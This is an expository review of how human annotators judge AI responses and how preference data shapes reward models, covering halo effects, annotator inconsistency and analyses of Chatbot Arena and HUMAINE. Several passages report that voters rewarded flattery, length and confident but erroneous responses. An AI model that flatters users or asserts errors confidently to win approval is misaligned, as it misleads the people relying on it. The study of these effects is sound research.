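How long an annotator spends on a passage doesn't show whether it counted for or against the response. In one example, a user asks for flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other digresses about using mayonnaise as a weapon. The annotator lingered on that digression and then chose the response that contained it.

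Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. That corresponds to two annotators agreeing on roughly 62 per cent of pairs, if people chose each side about equally often. Annotators who agreed were more likely to have re-read something. Those who disagreed went back and forth between the responses more often and read more slowly, which suggests they found the pair hard.

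People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. Ignoring ties, people who pick their favoured response 80 per cent of the time would be this consistent, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two such people with identical preferences would also agree only 68 per cent of the time, not far above the figure for PreferRead. The sample is tiny and the material is different, but much of the disagreement between annotators could come from this inconsistency rather than from differences in how they combine the good and bad parts.

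### Which faults lower an overall score

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of people rate responses overall and another check them for faults. The first group rated each response from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important. The second answered ten yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it refused a reasonable request, repeated itself or contained a factual error. The responses were 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest came from the original datasets.

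Hosking and colleagues then fitted a Lasso regression to predict the overall score from the error marks. This method gives a weight of zero to any type of error that adds little to the prediction, and the other weights show how much each type lowers the score. Six of the ten types had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency (misstating something in the user's request) had much smaller ones. The types with zero weight, including harmful content and poor grammar, were also the rarest, so the regression had few examples of them.

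The low weight for factual errors could mean that annotators don't much mind them, or that they don't notice them. The people marking errors were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, while those giving overall scores only had to say how happy they would be with the response. The marks were also less reliable for factual errors, with agreement of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.94 for refusals. Unreliable marks push a regression weight towards zero. The result therefore shows that you can learn little about factual errors from an overall score, but it doesn't show that people would knowingly accept them. The regression also assumes the sum rule, so it couldn't have detected annotators who judged a response by its worst part.

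The attention checks in the same experiment showed a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgements of separate qualities. In each check, one of the two responses was the model's answer to a different prompt. Participants correctly rated this misplaced response lower over 97 per cent of the time and marked it down for relevance. They also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced responses, although appearing under the wrong prompt does not make a statement less true and the instructions were to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. They did not report more repetition or refusals.

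Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early opinion of a response and then expect to find faults in it if that opinion is poor. This fits the results, since the halo affected qualities that take work to check but not those that are obvious at a glance. Some participants may also have misunderstood the question and judged accuracy relative to the prompt.

The participants who marked errors also gave an overall score, and for almost every type of error this score matched the marks more closely than the other group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which a checklist makes people give more weight to the faults it lists. A halo effect could produce the same pattern, because the same person gave both the marks and the score. Either effect could have influenced the InstructGPT data, since OpenAI's annotators ticked boxes for specific faults before ranking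 the responses.

Something similar happens with reasons given in words. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes evaluations of literary style in which the labels identifying the human and AI texts were sometimes swapped. When the verdict flipped with the labels, the stated reasons on separate criteria tended to flip too. An annotator who dislikes B's brevity might likewise rate B as less accurate, so ratings of separate qualities are not independent evidence of why someone preferred a response.

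Judgements of separate qualities don't always follow the verdict, though. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in AI judges, includes a pair of responses on which seven people all agreed that one was more qualified, meaning more cautious, and the other more direct. Five of them preferred the direct response and two preferred the cautious one. This is a real case of what happens in the rice example, where two annotators agree about every part but choose differently. However, it is only one pair, and it may show no sign of a halo because caution and directness are easy to see.

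### Errors stated with confidence

Hosking and colleagues suspected that a confident tone hides errors. For a second experiment they produced 1,500 new responses, some with a hidden instruction telling the model to sound cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive. (Other versions varied how complex the language was.) Crowdworkers marked errors as before, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the percentage of responses in which each found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

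| Instruction about tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Crowdworkers found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious responses, about a fifth of the researchers' rate in ordinary ones and an eleventh in authoritative ones. The crowdworkers thought the cautious responses had the most errors, but the researchers counted the fewest in them, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

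The researchers' figures are rough. They checked 300 examples across five versions, or about 60 for each, so the gap between 12.5 and 24.6 per cent is a difference of only a handful of responses. They also knew what they were testing. Still, the crowdworkers' estimates are based on more responses and move in the opposite direction.

If this holds for the rice question, an annotator is more likely to accept "it keeps for ten days" than "I'm not sure, but it may keep for ten days", although the second would mislead fewer people. Tone also affected the overall score, with cautious responses rated lowest and authoritative ones rated slightly higher than normal ones. Across all responses, the correlation between perceived assertiveness and quality was 0.68, though good responses may also come across as more assertive.

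Hosking and colleagues also found early signs that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. The models differed in many other ways, so preference training may not be the cause.

Later evidence supports some of this. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) relates people's ratings of AI responses to measurable features of the text, after accounting for the prompt, the model and the position on screen. Ratings were 2.1 points lower for each standard deviation (a measure of how much a feature typically varies) increase in refusals and disclaimers. Length had the strongest association with ratings, at 5.6 points, compared with 3.7 for relevance to the prompt. People in Hosking and colleagues' data also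 preferred longer responses, until the text became repetitive.

Markers of caution were associated with a difference of only 0.05 points. This seems to conflict with the experiment on tone, but Hosking and colleagues changed the manner of the whole response, and a model told to sound unfamiliar with a topic does more than add a few hedging phrases. The newer results are also only correlations. All the measured features together, including which model wrote the response, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings within a conversation.

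### Whether people add up the parts

None of these experiments can identify an annotator's combining rule, because nobody knows what each part was worth to the annotator. Knox and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching people the values. Their participants learned a game in which a van drives around a grid. Each move costs one or two dollars, a roadblock costs one, and hitting a sheep costs 50. A coin earns one dollar, and reaching the destination earns 50. After playing, participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. Knox and colleagues removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

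The researchers tested whether people chose by partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within a clip, or by regret, which also counts how well placed the van is at the end. The average loss, calculated as it is for a reward model, was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. The partial return model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of 54 per cent, and the regret model 57 per cent. Regret did better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. Among pairs of clips whose sums differed by the same amount, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed.

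This is good evidence that people don't only add up what they see. It matters more for turns in a conversation than for whole responses to a single prompt, where the two models can give the same prediction. Knox and colleagues did not test whether people averaged the parts or judged by the worst one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same kind of game to see whether people could learn to follow a given rule. They tried three approaches, and tested the training both on the original game and on a new one:

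| What changed | Choices moved towards the sum of rewards | Choices moved towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Each clip's sum or regret appeared on screen | Yes | Yes |
| People trained in the rule on the same game | Yes | Yes |
| People trained in the rule, then judged a new game | Yes | No |
| The question had different wording | Slightly | No clear change |

Displaying the figures worked even though nobody told participants to use them. Each group had about 40 people. The figures can't be displayed in real annotation, where the true values are unknown, but annotators can be trained. In the training experiment, groups of ten learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback and then judged 50 pairs.

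Training in the sum rule carried over to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that calculating regret tired people out, and participants in the regret group did report more trouble focusing. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's choices already fitted regret fairly well. They fitted it better than the choices of people trained in the sum rule fitted the sum.

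Rewording the question, which was tested with nine people in each group, had the weakest effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards the sum of rewards. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about expected outcomes, but the only significant shift was an unintended one towards regret.

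Training people to follow a rule did not always make their labels more useful. People trained in the sum rule (partial return) on the original game followed it more closely, but a model that assumed this rule learned worse rewards from their choices than from untrained people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to gaps in what choices based on partial return can reveal about the rewards, such as whether a constant has been added to every reward.

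These experiments all used games, and with nine or ten people in a group, they could easily have missed a real effect. If the results apply to text, a developer who wants annotators to combine parts in a particular way should choose a simple rule and let them practise it, because changing a sentence in the instructions may not be enough.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Developers can also ask annotators to score each response separately. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students rate individual responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, choose between the same responses in pairs, with the option of no preference. Two students judged each of the 720 pairs, half of which came from the helpful set of Anthropic's data and half from the harmless set. The researchers deliberately left "quality"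 undefined in the instructions.

Ratings and comparisons were about equally reliable here, although comparisons are often said to be more reliable. When Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out a winner from each student's two ratings, two students gave the same result 54 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent when students compared the responses directly. Agreement beyond chance was almost the same, with a kappa of 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for comparisons.

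A student's ratings of two responses matched their direct choice between them for only 60 per cent of pairs. Most of the mismatches were a tie in one format and a winner in the other, but students picked opposite winners in about 12 per cent of cases. Only about a quarter of the pairs that strongly divided students in one format also did so in the other, so a filter that removes controversial pairs would remove mostly different ones depending on which format the developer used.

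Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. They may be right, but the students never repeated a task in the same format, so some of the change could be ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten people chose the same response only 68 per cent of the time when the format stayed the same.

Comparisons did better in a similar test in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in both formats, on overall quality and four separate qualities such as composition. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings. The advantage remained when the researchers used equal numbers of judgements from each format. The experts had explicit criteria, whereas the students had to decide for themselves what quality meant.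 Comparisons remove differences in how people use a five-point scale, but not in what they value.

### When the question changes the weights

The psychologists Tversky, Sattath and Slovic studied similar reversals in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), which compared choosing with matching. In a matching task, people see two options with one value missing and fill it in so that the options are equally attractive. Someone who answers consistently should then find it hard to choose between them. Instead, people tend to choose the option that is better on the most important attribute, which is called the prominence effect.

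In a matching task on the rice question, an annotator would not be shown how much good advice A contains and would say how much A would need to be as good as B. An annotator who answers 5 points, the amount A actually has, should be indifferent between the two responses. But if accuracy matters most to them, the prominence effect predicts that they will usually choose B. A developer who inferred the weights from those choices would conclude that errors matter more to the annotator than the matching answer implied.

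*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends the finding to other ways of asking. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose or stated the strength of their preference than when they matched options or put a price on them. Ratings fell in between. The main quality should therefore count more in preference labels, with or without a stated strength, than in ratings, matching or pricing.

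Psychologists disagree about the explanation. Tversky and colleagues proposed that the task changes the weight people give each attribute. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) also found that people's rankings of gambles depended on how they were asked, but their data did not fit that theory. They argued that the method of asking changes how people process the information. For AI responses, the question is whether a new format would change the weight an annotator gives each attribute or the whole rule they use to combine attributes.

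Preferences can also reverse depending on whether people see the options together. Hsee (1996) asked people to value two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 if it was the intact one and $20 if it was the torn one. People who saw both offered more for the one with more entries.

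Hsee (1998) studied the closest parallel to a mixed response, a set of dishes with some pieces broken. People who saw one set at a time valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set that had the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets together preferred the larger one. The first result is what we would expect if people average the parts, and the second if they add them up.

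Hsee's evaluability hypothesis says that people who see only one option judge it by the features that are easy to evaluate on their own. Anyone can see that a dictionary's cover is torn, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) reviewed many studies with this pattern and found that the hypothesis could account for them.

If the same thing happens with AI responses, annotators should rate single responses largely on visible flaws such as clumsy formatting, but favor completeness when they compare two. An annotator who sees only B might never notice that it doesn't explain how to cool the rice, but the omission is obvious beside A. The annotator would also see that one response says ten days and the other says one, which might prompt them to check. It is hard to predict which response would benefit more from the comparison.

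No published experiment appears to have tested either the prominence effect or Hsee's reversal on AI responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev came closest, but they did not report which qualities counted for more or less when the format changed. A proper test would need pairs of responses with known merits and faults, such as a complete response with one error and a short response with none. It would compare ratings, choices and matching answers for the same pairs.

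It is also unclear which format a developer should trust. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either joint or separate evaluation is reliable, and says the experiments don't settle it. Seeing two responses makes it easier to notice what one lacks. But chatbot users normally see one response at a time, so they may never notice the quality that decides a comparison.

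## Statistical analyses of existing preference data

Public preference datasets contain many thousands of choices between mixed responses, far more than the experiments above collected. Researchers can use these choices to estimate what people valued, without collecting new ones. They describe how the two responses in each pair differ, then find the weights on those differences that best predict which response people chose.

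### From choices to weights

The usual tool is logistic regression. It has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with a weighted sum of differences in place of the gap between two scores:

P(A chosen) = sigmoid( w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂ + … )

Each d is the difference between A and B on one quality, and each w is a weight that the regression estimates. One label only sets a limit on the ratio between two weights, but thousands of labels on pairs with different mixtures can narrow that ratio to a small range, provided that people add up the qualities.

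*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to about 5,200 non-tied votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people talk to two anonymous models and pick the better one. GPT-4 Turbo assessed the responses on most of 29 qualities, such as friendliness, clarity and freedom from severe errors. For each quality, a pair scored +1 if the first response was better, −1 if the second was, and 0 if they were equal. The rice pair would score +1 for rich information, because A has more of it, and −1 for freedom from severe errors, because B has fewer.

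With this coding, sigmoid(w) is the chance that a response wins if it is better on one quality and equal on the others. The chance was 62.9 per cent for fewer severe errors, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.53. If richer information had a hypothetical weight of 0.4, A's chance of winning would be sigmoid(0.4 − 0.53), or 47 per cent.

Moderate and minor errors had little effect on votes. Other things being equal, a response with fewer moderate errors won 52.5 per cent of the time, and one with fewer minor errors won 49 per cent of the time. Voters disliked responses that admitted a limit on what the model could do. When their prompt expressed an opinion, they favoured support for that opinion over any other quality.

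GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs and chose the response with fewer severe errors 76.2 per cent of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to the voters, because GPT-4 Turbo had also identified the errors. As in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the weight combines how much people mind errors with how often they notice them.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their regression treats each quality as acting independently. If voters put accuracy first, extra advice would decide only the pairs whose responses were equally accurate. The regression would still give advice the same weight in every pair, which would be too low for those pairs and too high for the rest.

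### Four qualities and an overall winner

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a continuing study by the company Prolific. Participants in Britain and the United States choose a topic and talk to two anonymous models side by side for at least three turns, with every message going to both. They then pick a winner or a tie on each of four qualities: task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the conversation flows; and trust, ethics and safety. They also pick an overall winner.

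Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers data up to June 2026, sorts 48,864 votes by how the four qualities lined up with the overall winner. It also gives people's average answer, from 1 to 5, when asked how likely they would be to use the winner again:

| Type of vote | Share | How the four qualities lined up | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | about 42% | All favoured the winner, with at most one tie | 4.52 |
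| Focus | about 41% | Some favoured the winner and the rest were ties | 4.40 |
| Flip | about 17% | At least one favoured the loser | 4.27 |

In about one vote in six, people considered the response they rejected better in some respect. In these votes, they were also a little less keen to use the winner again. An ordinary preference label would not distinguish these votes from those in which the winner was better in every respect.

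The true share of mixed pairs is probably higher than 17 per cent, because a participant can combine good and bad parts in a single answer. In the rice example, A's good tips and its wrong storage time both affect task performance, so a participant would have to weigh them together when judging it. If the participant judged A better on task performance, the vote could easily be a sweep. It would be a flip only if the participant counted the error separately, under trust. Prolific found that votes in which trust favoured the loser clustered in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion.

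Among the 9,681 participants with at least two comparisons, someone who had given a pattern of answers once was on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to give it again. Prolific takes this as evidence that people have stable styles of judgement. Some of the repetition may come from how people fill in forms, since a participant who clicks the same side on every question will produce a sweep every time.

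Answers about separate qualities may also reflect the overall choice. When Prolific ran a factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind related answers, one factor explained 65 per cent of the variance in the five answers. Prolific calls this a halo effect, but a model that is better at one thing is often better at others too, and the answers alone can't distinguish the two explanations. If people mark A as better on style because they have already decided that A won, a regression will give style a large weight even though it didn't influence their choice.

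The pilot study, in which 514 people rated conversations on 30 measures, gave an early sign of this. Petrova and colleagues tried to treat task effectiveness and reasoning as separate qualities, but the estimated correlation between them was 1.006. A real correlation can't exceed 1, so the estimate meant that people's ratings did not separate the two, and the team merged them.

In the earlier HUMAINE data that Petrova and colleagues analysed, participants declared a tie in 65 per cent of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10 per cent of comparisons on the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similarly safe, or that everyday conversations seldom test their safety. Whatever the reason, a quality that rarely differs between responses can decide few choices, so we can learn little from these votes about how much people care about it.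 If both responses in every pair gave the same storage time for rice, for example, no regression could estimate the weight of food safety, even if annotators cared about nothing else.

### Substance, flattery and length

To avoid relying on people's own ratings, Prolific had a language model score responses on other measures across 49,383 votes. It reports the results as odds ratios. The odds ratio of 1.49 for substance means that a response one standard deviation ahead on substance has its odds of winning multiplied by 1.49, which turns an even chance into 60 per cent.

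| Measure | All votes pooled | Allowing for each model's overall strength |
|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Flattery | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 |

In the pooled figures, a quality's apparent effect can include the effects of anything else that successful models have in common. The second column removes most of this distortion by comparing each result with what the two models' overall records would predict. Flattery then raises an even chance of winning to only 53 per cent. By this measure, more than half of its apparent effect arose because flattering models tended to win more often anyway.

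The pooled figure for flattery is higher than the adjusted one, so the more flattering models must on the whole have been the stronger ones. Prolific says the gap arises because some weak models happen to be sycophantic, but weak models lose often, so more flattery from them would make the pooled figure lower, not higher.

The adjusted figures are still correlations. Prolific found that the effect of flattery was unchanged after controlling for substance, so flattering responses did not win simply because they were more useful. But they may have won because they were warmer or more enthusiastic, and nobody tested this by comparing versions of the same response with and without the flattery.

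The result for verbosity seems to conflict with *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, where length had the strongest association with people's ratings. This is possibly because HUMAINE's score comes from a language model, which may have counted padding more than useful detail. Participants' comments suggest that they care about the difference between the two, since they praised the same models for thorough answers and complained about "walls of text".

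### Why prediction stops at 66 per cent

Using everything it could measure about the conversations, Prolific correctly predicted the winner about 66 per cent of the time. Several attempts to do better failed:

- A language model that read both responses and picked a winner changed accuracy by about one point, even when it also had the participant's past reasoning.
- Sorting participants into hidden groups with different preferences brought no improvement.
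- Another language model looked at people's choices and proposed reasons for them, such as that the winner committed to a recommendation. When Prolific scored responses for these features without revealing who had won, adding the scores made predictions 1.4 points worse.

The last result is grounds for caution about explanations in general, because the reasons sounded convincing to someone who knew the outcome but didn't help predict it.

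Prolific suggests that 66 per cent accuracy is close to a natural limit because one factor explains 65 per cent of the variance in ratings. But accuracy and explained variance are different measures, so there is no reason for the two figures to match. A coin toss, for example, predicts half of all choices correctly while explaining none of the variance.

How often people repeat their own choices would be a better guide to the limit on prediction accuracy, but Prolific hasn't yet tested this. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their choices 68 per cent of the time. If HUMAINE's participants are equally inconsistent, even a perfect predictor would be right only 68 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across pairs. Better measurements could then improve accuracy by at most 2 to 14 points.

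Prolific also has a commercial interest in finding that software can't predict people's choices. It recruits and pays research participants, and it promotes HUMAINE on the page where it sells human data to AI developers.

### Letting the data suggest the qualities

Li and colleagues chose their qualities in advance, so they could have missed some that mattered. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the qualities automatically. It has three steps:

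1. Software converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four of them for each pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the responses, such as that one uses emojis. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the description doesn't match its values there.
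3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the choice, allowing for length:

P(A chosen) = sigmoid( α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count )

Here α is a constant, β is the weight of the feature, and γ is the weight of length. Each feature has its own regression, so its weight may partly reflect other features that tend to occur with it. The weights are therefore less suitable than Li and colleagues' for estimating how much of one quality people would give up for another.

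Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets: Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, Reddit votes, PRISM and Community Alignment (both built around conversations about values), the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the mixture used for the Tulu 3 models. They removed questions with an objectively correct answer, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. "It keeps for ten days" and "It keeps for one day" would have very similar embeddings, so the method would probably miss the most important fault in response A.

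The first two steps find a dataset's measurable preferences, the ways its paired responses differ, without using the labels. The third step finds the expressed preferences, the differences that predict people's choices.

PRISM and Community Alignment illustrate how the responses in a dataset limit which preferences it can measure. Both gave people the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model would engage with the topic. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they emphasised sustainability. A developer who wants to know what people think about sustainability would learn little from PRISM, however many labels it had. Developers can check how responses differ before paying annotators, because the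 check needs no labels.

Preferences differed sharply between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while in Anthropic's data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt in Anthropic's data. Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM's annotators disliked it. Developers often train on several datasets at once, so a model can be trained both toward and away from the same quality.

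A feature's weight can be misleading. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. The penalty does not seem to reflect hostility to the environment, since three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically left or centre. A reward model could still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even in response to a question about the environment.

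### Checks on the discovered features

Movva and colleagues compared predictions from their features with those of a reward model trained on the same data. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair whose first response won than to a random pair whose second response won. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so a handful of readable features captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The remaining third could include information that a short description can't express.

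They also used written explanations that some Community Alignment annotators gave for their choices. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4 per cent of the explanations matched at least one of the features active in the pair, compared with 33.3 per cent for features picked at random from the inactive ones. The features clearly relate to what people say about their choices, but a third of the explanations would have matched by chance. An explanation can also be a justification the annotator thought of afterwards.

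Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, many of which paired a correct refusal with an unsafe response, and swapped the winner and loser. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2 per cent on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, up from 8.9 per cent before the swap. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Performance on other subjects, such as mathematics, did not change significantly.

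This experiment shows that those labels caused much of the reward model's poor performance on safety. It doesn't show why voters chose the unsafe responses, and Movva and colleagues say that the features they identified may not be what influenced people. Swapping the labels also overrules the voters. In Coyne's terms, this makes sense if annotators are meant to extend the developer's judgement, but it needs a separate justification if their votes are meant to carry authority.

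### How much weight errors carry

Estimates of how much factual accuracy matters vary widely, partly because researchers calculate it differently. Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, studied 5,000 comparisons that OpenAI had collected between summaries of Reddit posts. They used GPT-4 to label features of each summary, such as whether it served the same purpose as the post or contained invented facts.

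They then counted every feature of the winning summary as beating every feature of the losing one, except for features the two shared. On the rice pair, a label for A would count as a win for "contains an error" over both "short" and "no errors". With enough pairs, the undeserved wins should partly cancel out, but features that usually appear together will still get credit for each other's wins. Hu and colleagues found, for example, that clear and fluent summaries also tended to contain fewer invented facts.

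Matching the purpose of the post ranked first in the resulting table, having no invented facts ranked seventh, and having many invented facts ranked last. People seem to have penalized summaries with many errors without giving much credit for complete accuracy, and a single invented fact made little difference. A regression that gives every error the same weight, whether it is the first or the fourth, would miss this pattern.

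Accuracy mattered far more in Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*. Three crowdworkers rated each of 1,200 answers to questions from Reddit, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT. They scored factuality from 0 to 3, and rated both the amount of information and the formality from −1 (too little) to +1 (too much). They also rated how acceptable the answer was overall, from 0 to 3. The best-fitting formula was

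acceptability = 3 − 2.048 × (3 − factuality) / 3 − 0.739 × |information| − 0.335 × |formality|

where the vertical bars mean that too much and too little are equally bad. Suppose B is fully accurate but has too little information, and A's only fault is its error. B's predicted acceptability is 2.26. If the annotator gives A 2 out of 3 for factuality, A scores 2.32 and narrowly wins. If the annotator gives it 1, A scores 1.63 and clearly loses.

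The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ratings on answers that Kamoda and colleagues had held back for testing. Factuality probably had a large weight because annotators were given ten relevant web pages and could check claims that Chatbot Arena voters would have had to take on trust. But the same people rated the separate qualities and the overall acceptability, so a halo effect could also have inflated the weights. The annotators also rated single answers, and people may weigh qualities differently when choosing between two.

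The exact weights mattered less when a model did the rating. When GPT-4 scored the three qualities, equal weights matched human judgments of acceptability slightly better than the fitted weights did, but equal weights did worse on two older sets of human comparisons. Kamoda and colleagues blame errors in the models' ratings. A large weight on factuality is less useful if the factuality scores are unreliable.

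Priorities also depend on the task. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, used a simpler measure of how closely each quality tracks people's choices:

factor score = (pairs where the winner had more of the quality − pairs where it had less) / all pairs

Matching the purpose of the original again scored highest for summaries of Reddit posts. Answering the main question scored highest for requests for academic advice and for questions answered from documents. The measure considers one quality at a time, so when a longer response wins because it contains more facts, the score for length also rises.

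Oh and colleagues applied the same measure to language models by asking them to write responses that deserved scores from 1 to 5. In all three tasks, length most strongly distinguished the high-scoring responses that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 wrote. But when GPT-4o chose between existing summaries, its ranking of the qualities had a correlation of 0.82 with the human ranking, compared with 0.16 when it wrote summaries. A model's choices between responses are therefore a poor guide to what it will emphasise when writing its own.

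### Different weights or mistakes

Most of these analyses give one set of weights for everyone, which treats disagreement as noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines what annotators disagreed about, using the individual labels from two datasets. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3, has three to five. Annotators favoured opposite responses in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs in which nobody had more than a slight preference.

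The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted the apparent causes of disagreement, often more than one for the same pair. These were the most common across the two datasets:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
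| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not from annotators' mistakes. Even the last row doesn't necessarily involve a mistake. Two people might disagree about the rice responses because one missed the ten-day error, or because both noticed it and one considered it less serious. Only the first is a mistake, but the pair looks the same in either case.

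The same uncertainty affects the other rows, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses without asking the annotators. If two responses are equally good but one is longer, annotators might choose almost at random, and length would still look like the reason they disagreed. Asking the same annotators again would help distinguish taste from chance, since people choosing by taste should give the same answer twice.

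Movva and colleagues offer firmer evidence, because many Community Alignment annotators judged enough conversations for the researchers to estimate personal weights. Annotators varied most over format. As a group they strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. Carelessness can't easily explain this, because it would move an annotator's weight towards zero, but these annotators consistently leaned the other way. Learning a personal weight for this feature from up to 16 of an annotator's conversations raised the AUC of predictions about that person by about 1 per cent.

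Standard reward models do not reflect disagreement among annotators well. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, which use a five-point scale, and measured the gap between its scores for the two responses. The average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie. When some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie.

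Like Siththaranjan and colleagues, they then trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response, using every annotator's label instead of a combined label. These models were better than standard reward models at distinguishing pairs on which annotators disagreed from pairs on which they agreed, with an AUC 0.16 higher.

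## Datasets that mark the good and bad parts of a response

The analyses above used thousands of choices to infer which parts of a response mattered to people. Some projects instead ask annotators to mark those parts. On the rice question, an annotator would highlight "It keeps for ten days" in response A and record that it is false. Unlike a preference label for B, this mark, called a span label, shows a developer what was wrong with A and where. But most training methods need a number, so someone still has to decide how to combine the marks into one.

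### Three types of error

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to answer ambiguous questions using Wikipedia passages. One of the questions is who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. A full answer includes both Robert Borden and Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him that year.

Fifteen crowdworkers who had done well on a trial task looked for three types of error in about 3,350 responses. The team recorded each type at a different length of text:

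| Type of error | Text judged | Two annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Clause (split at commas and semicolons) | 83% |
| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole response | 85% |

They chose these lengths because two people rarely highlighted exactly the same words, but usually agreed on whether a clause or sentence contained an error. Some of this agreement is due to chance. About 75 per cent of the responses were incomplete, so two people who each labelled 75 per cent of responses incomplete at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Agreement of 85 per cent therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, which is still good for this kind of work.

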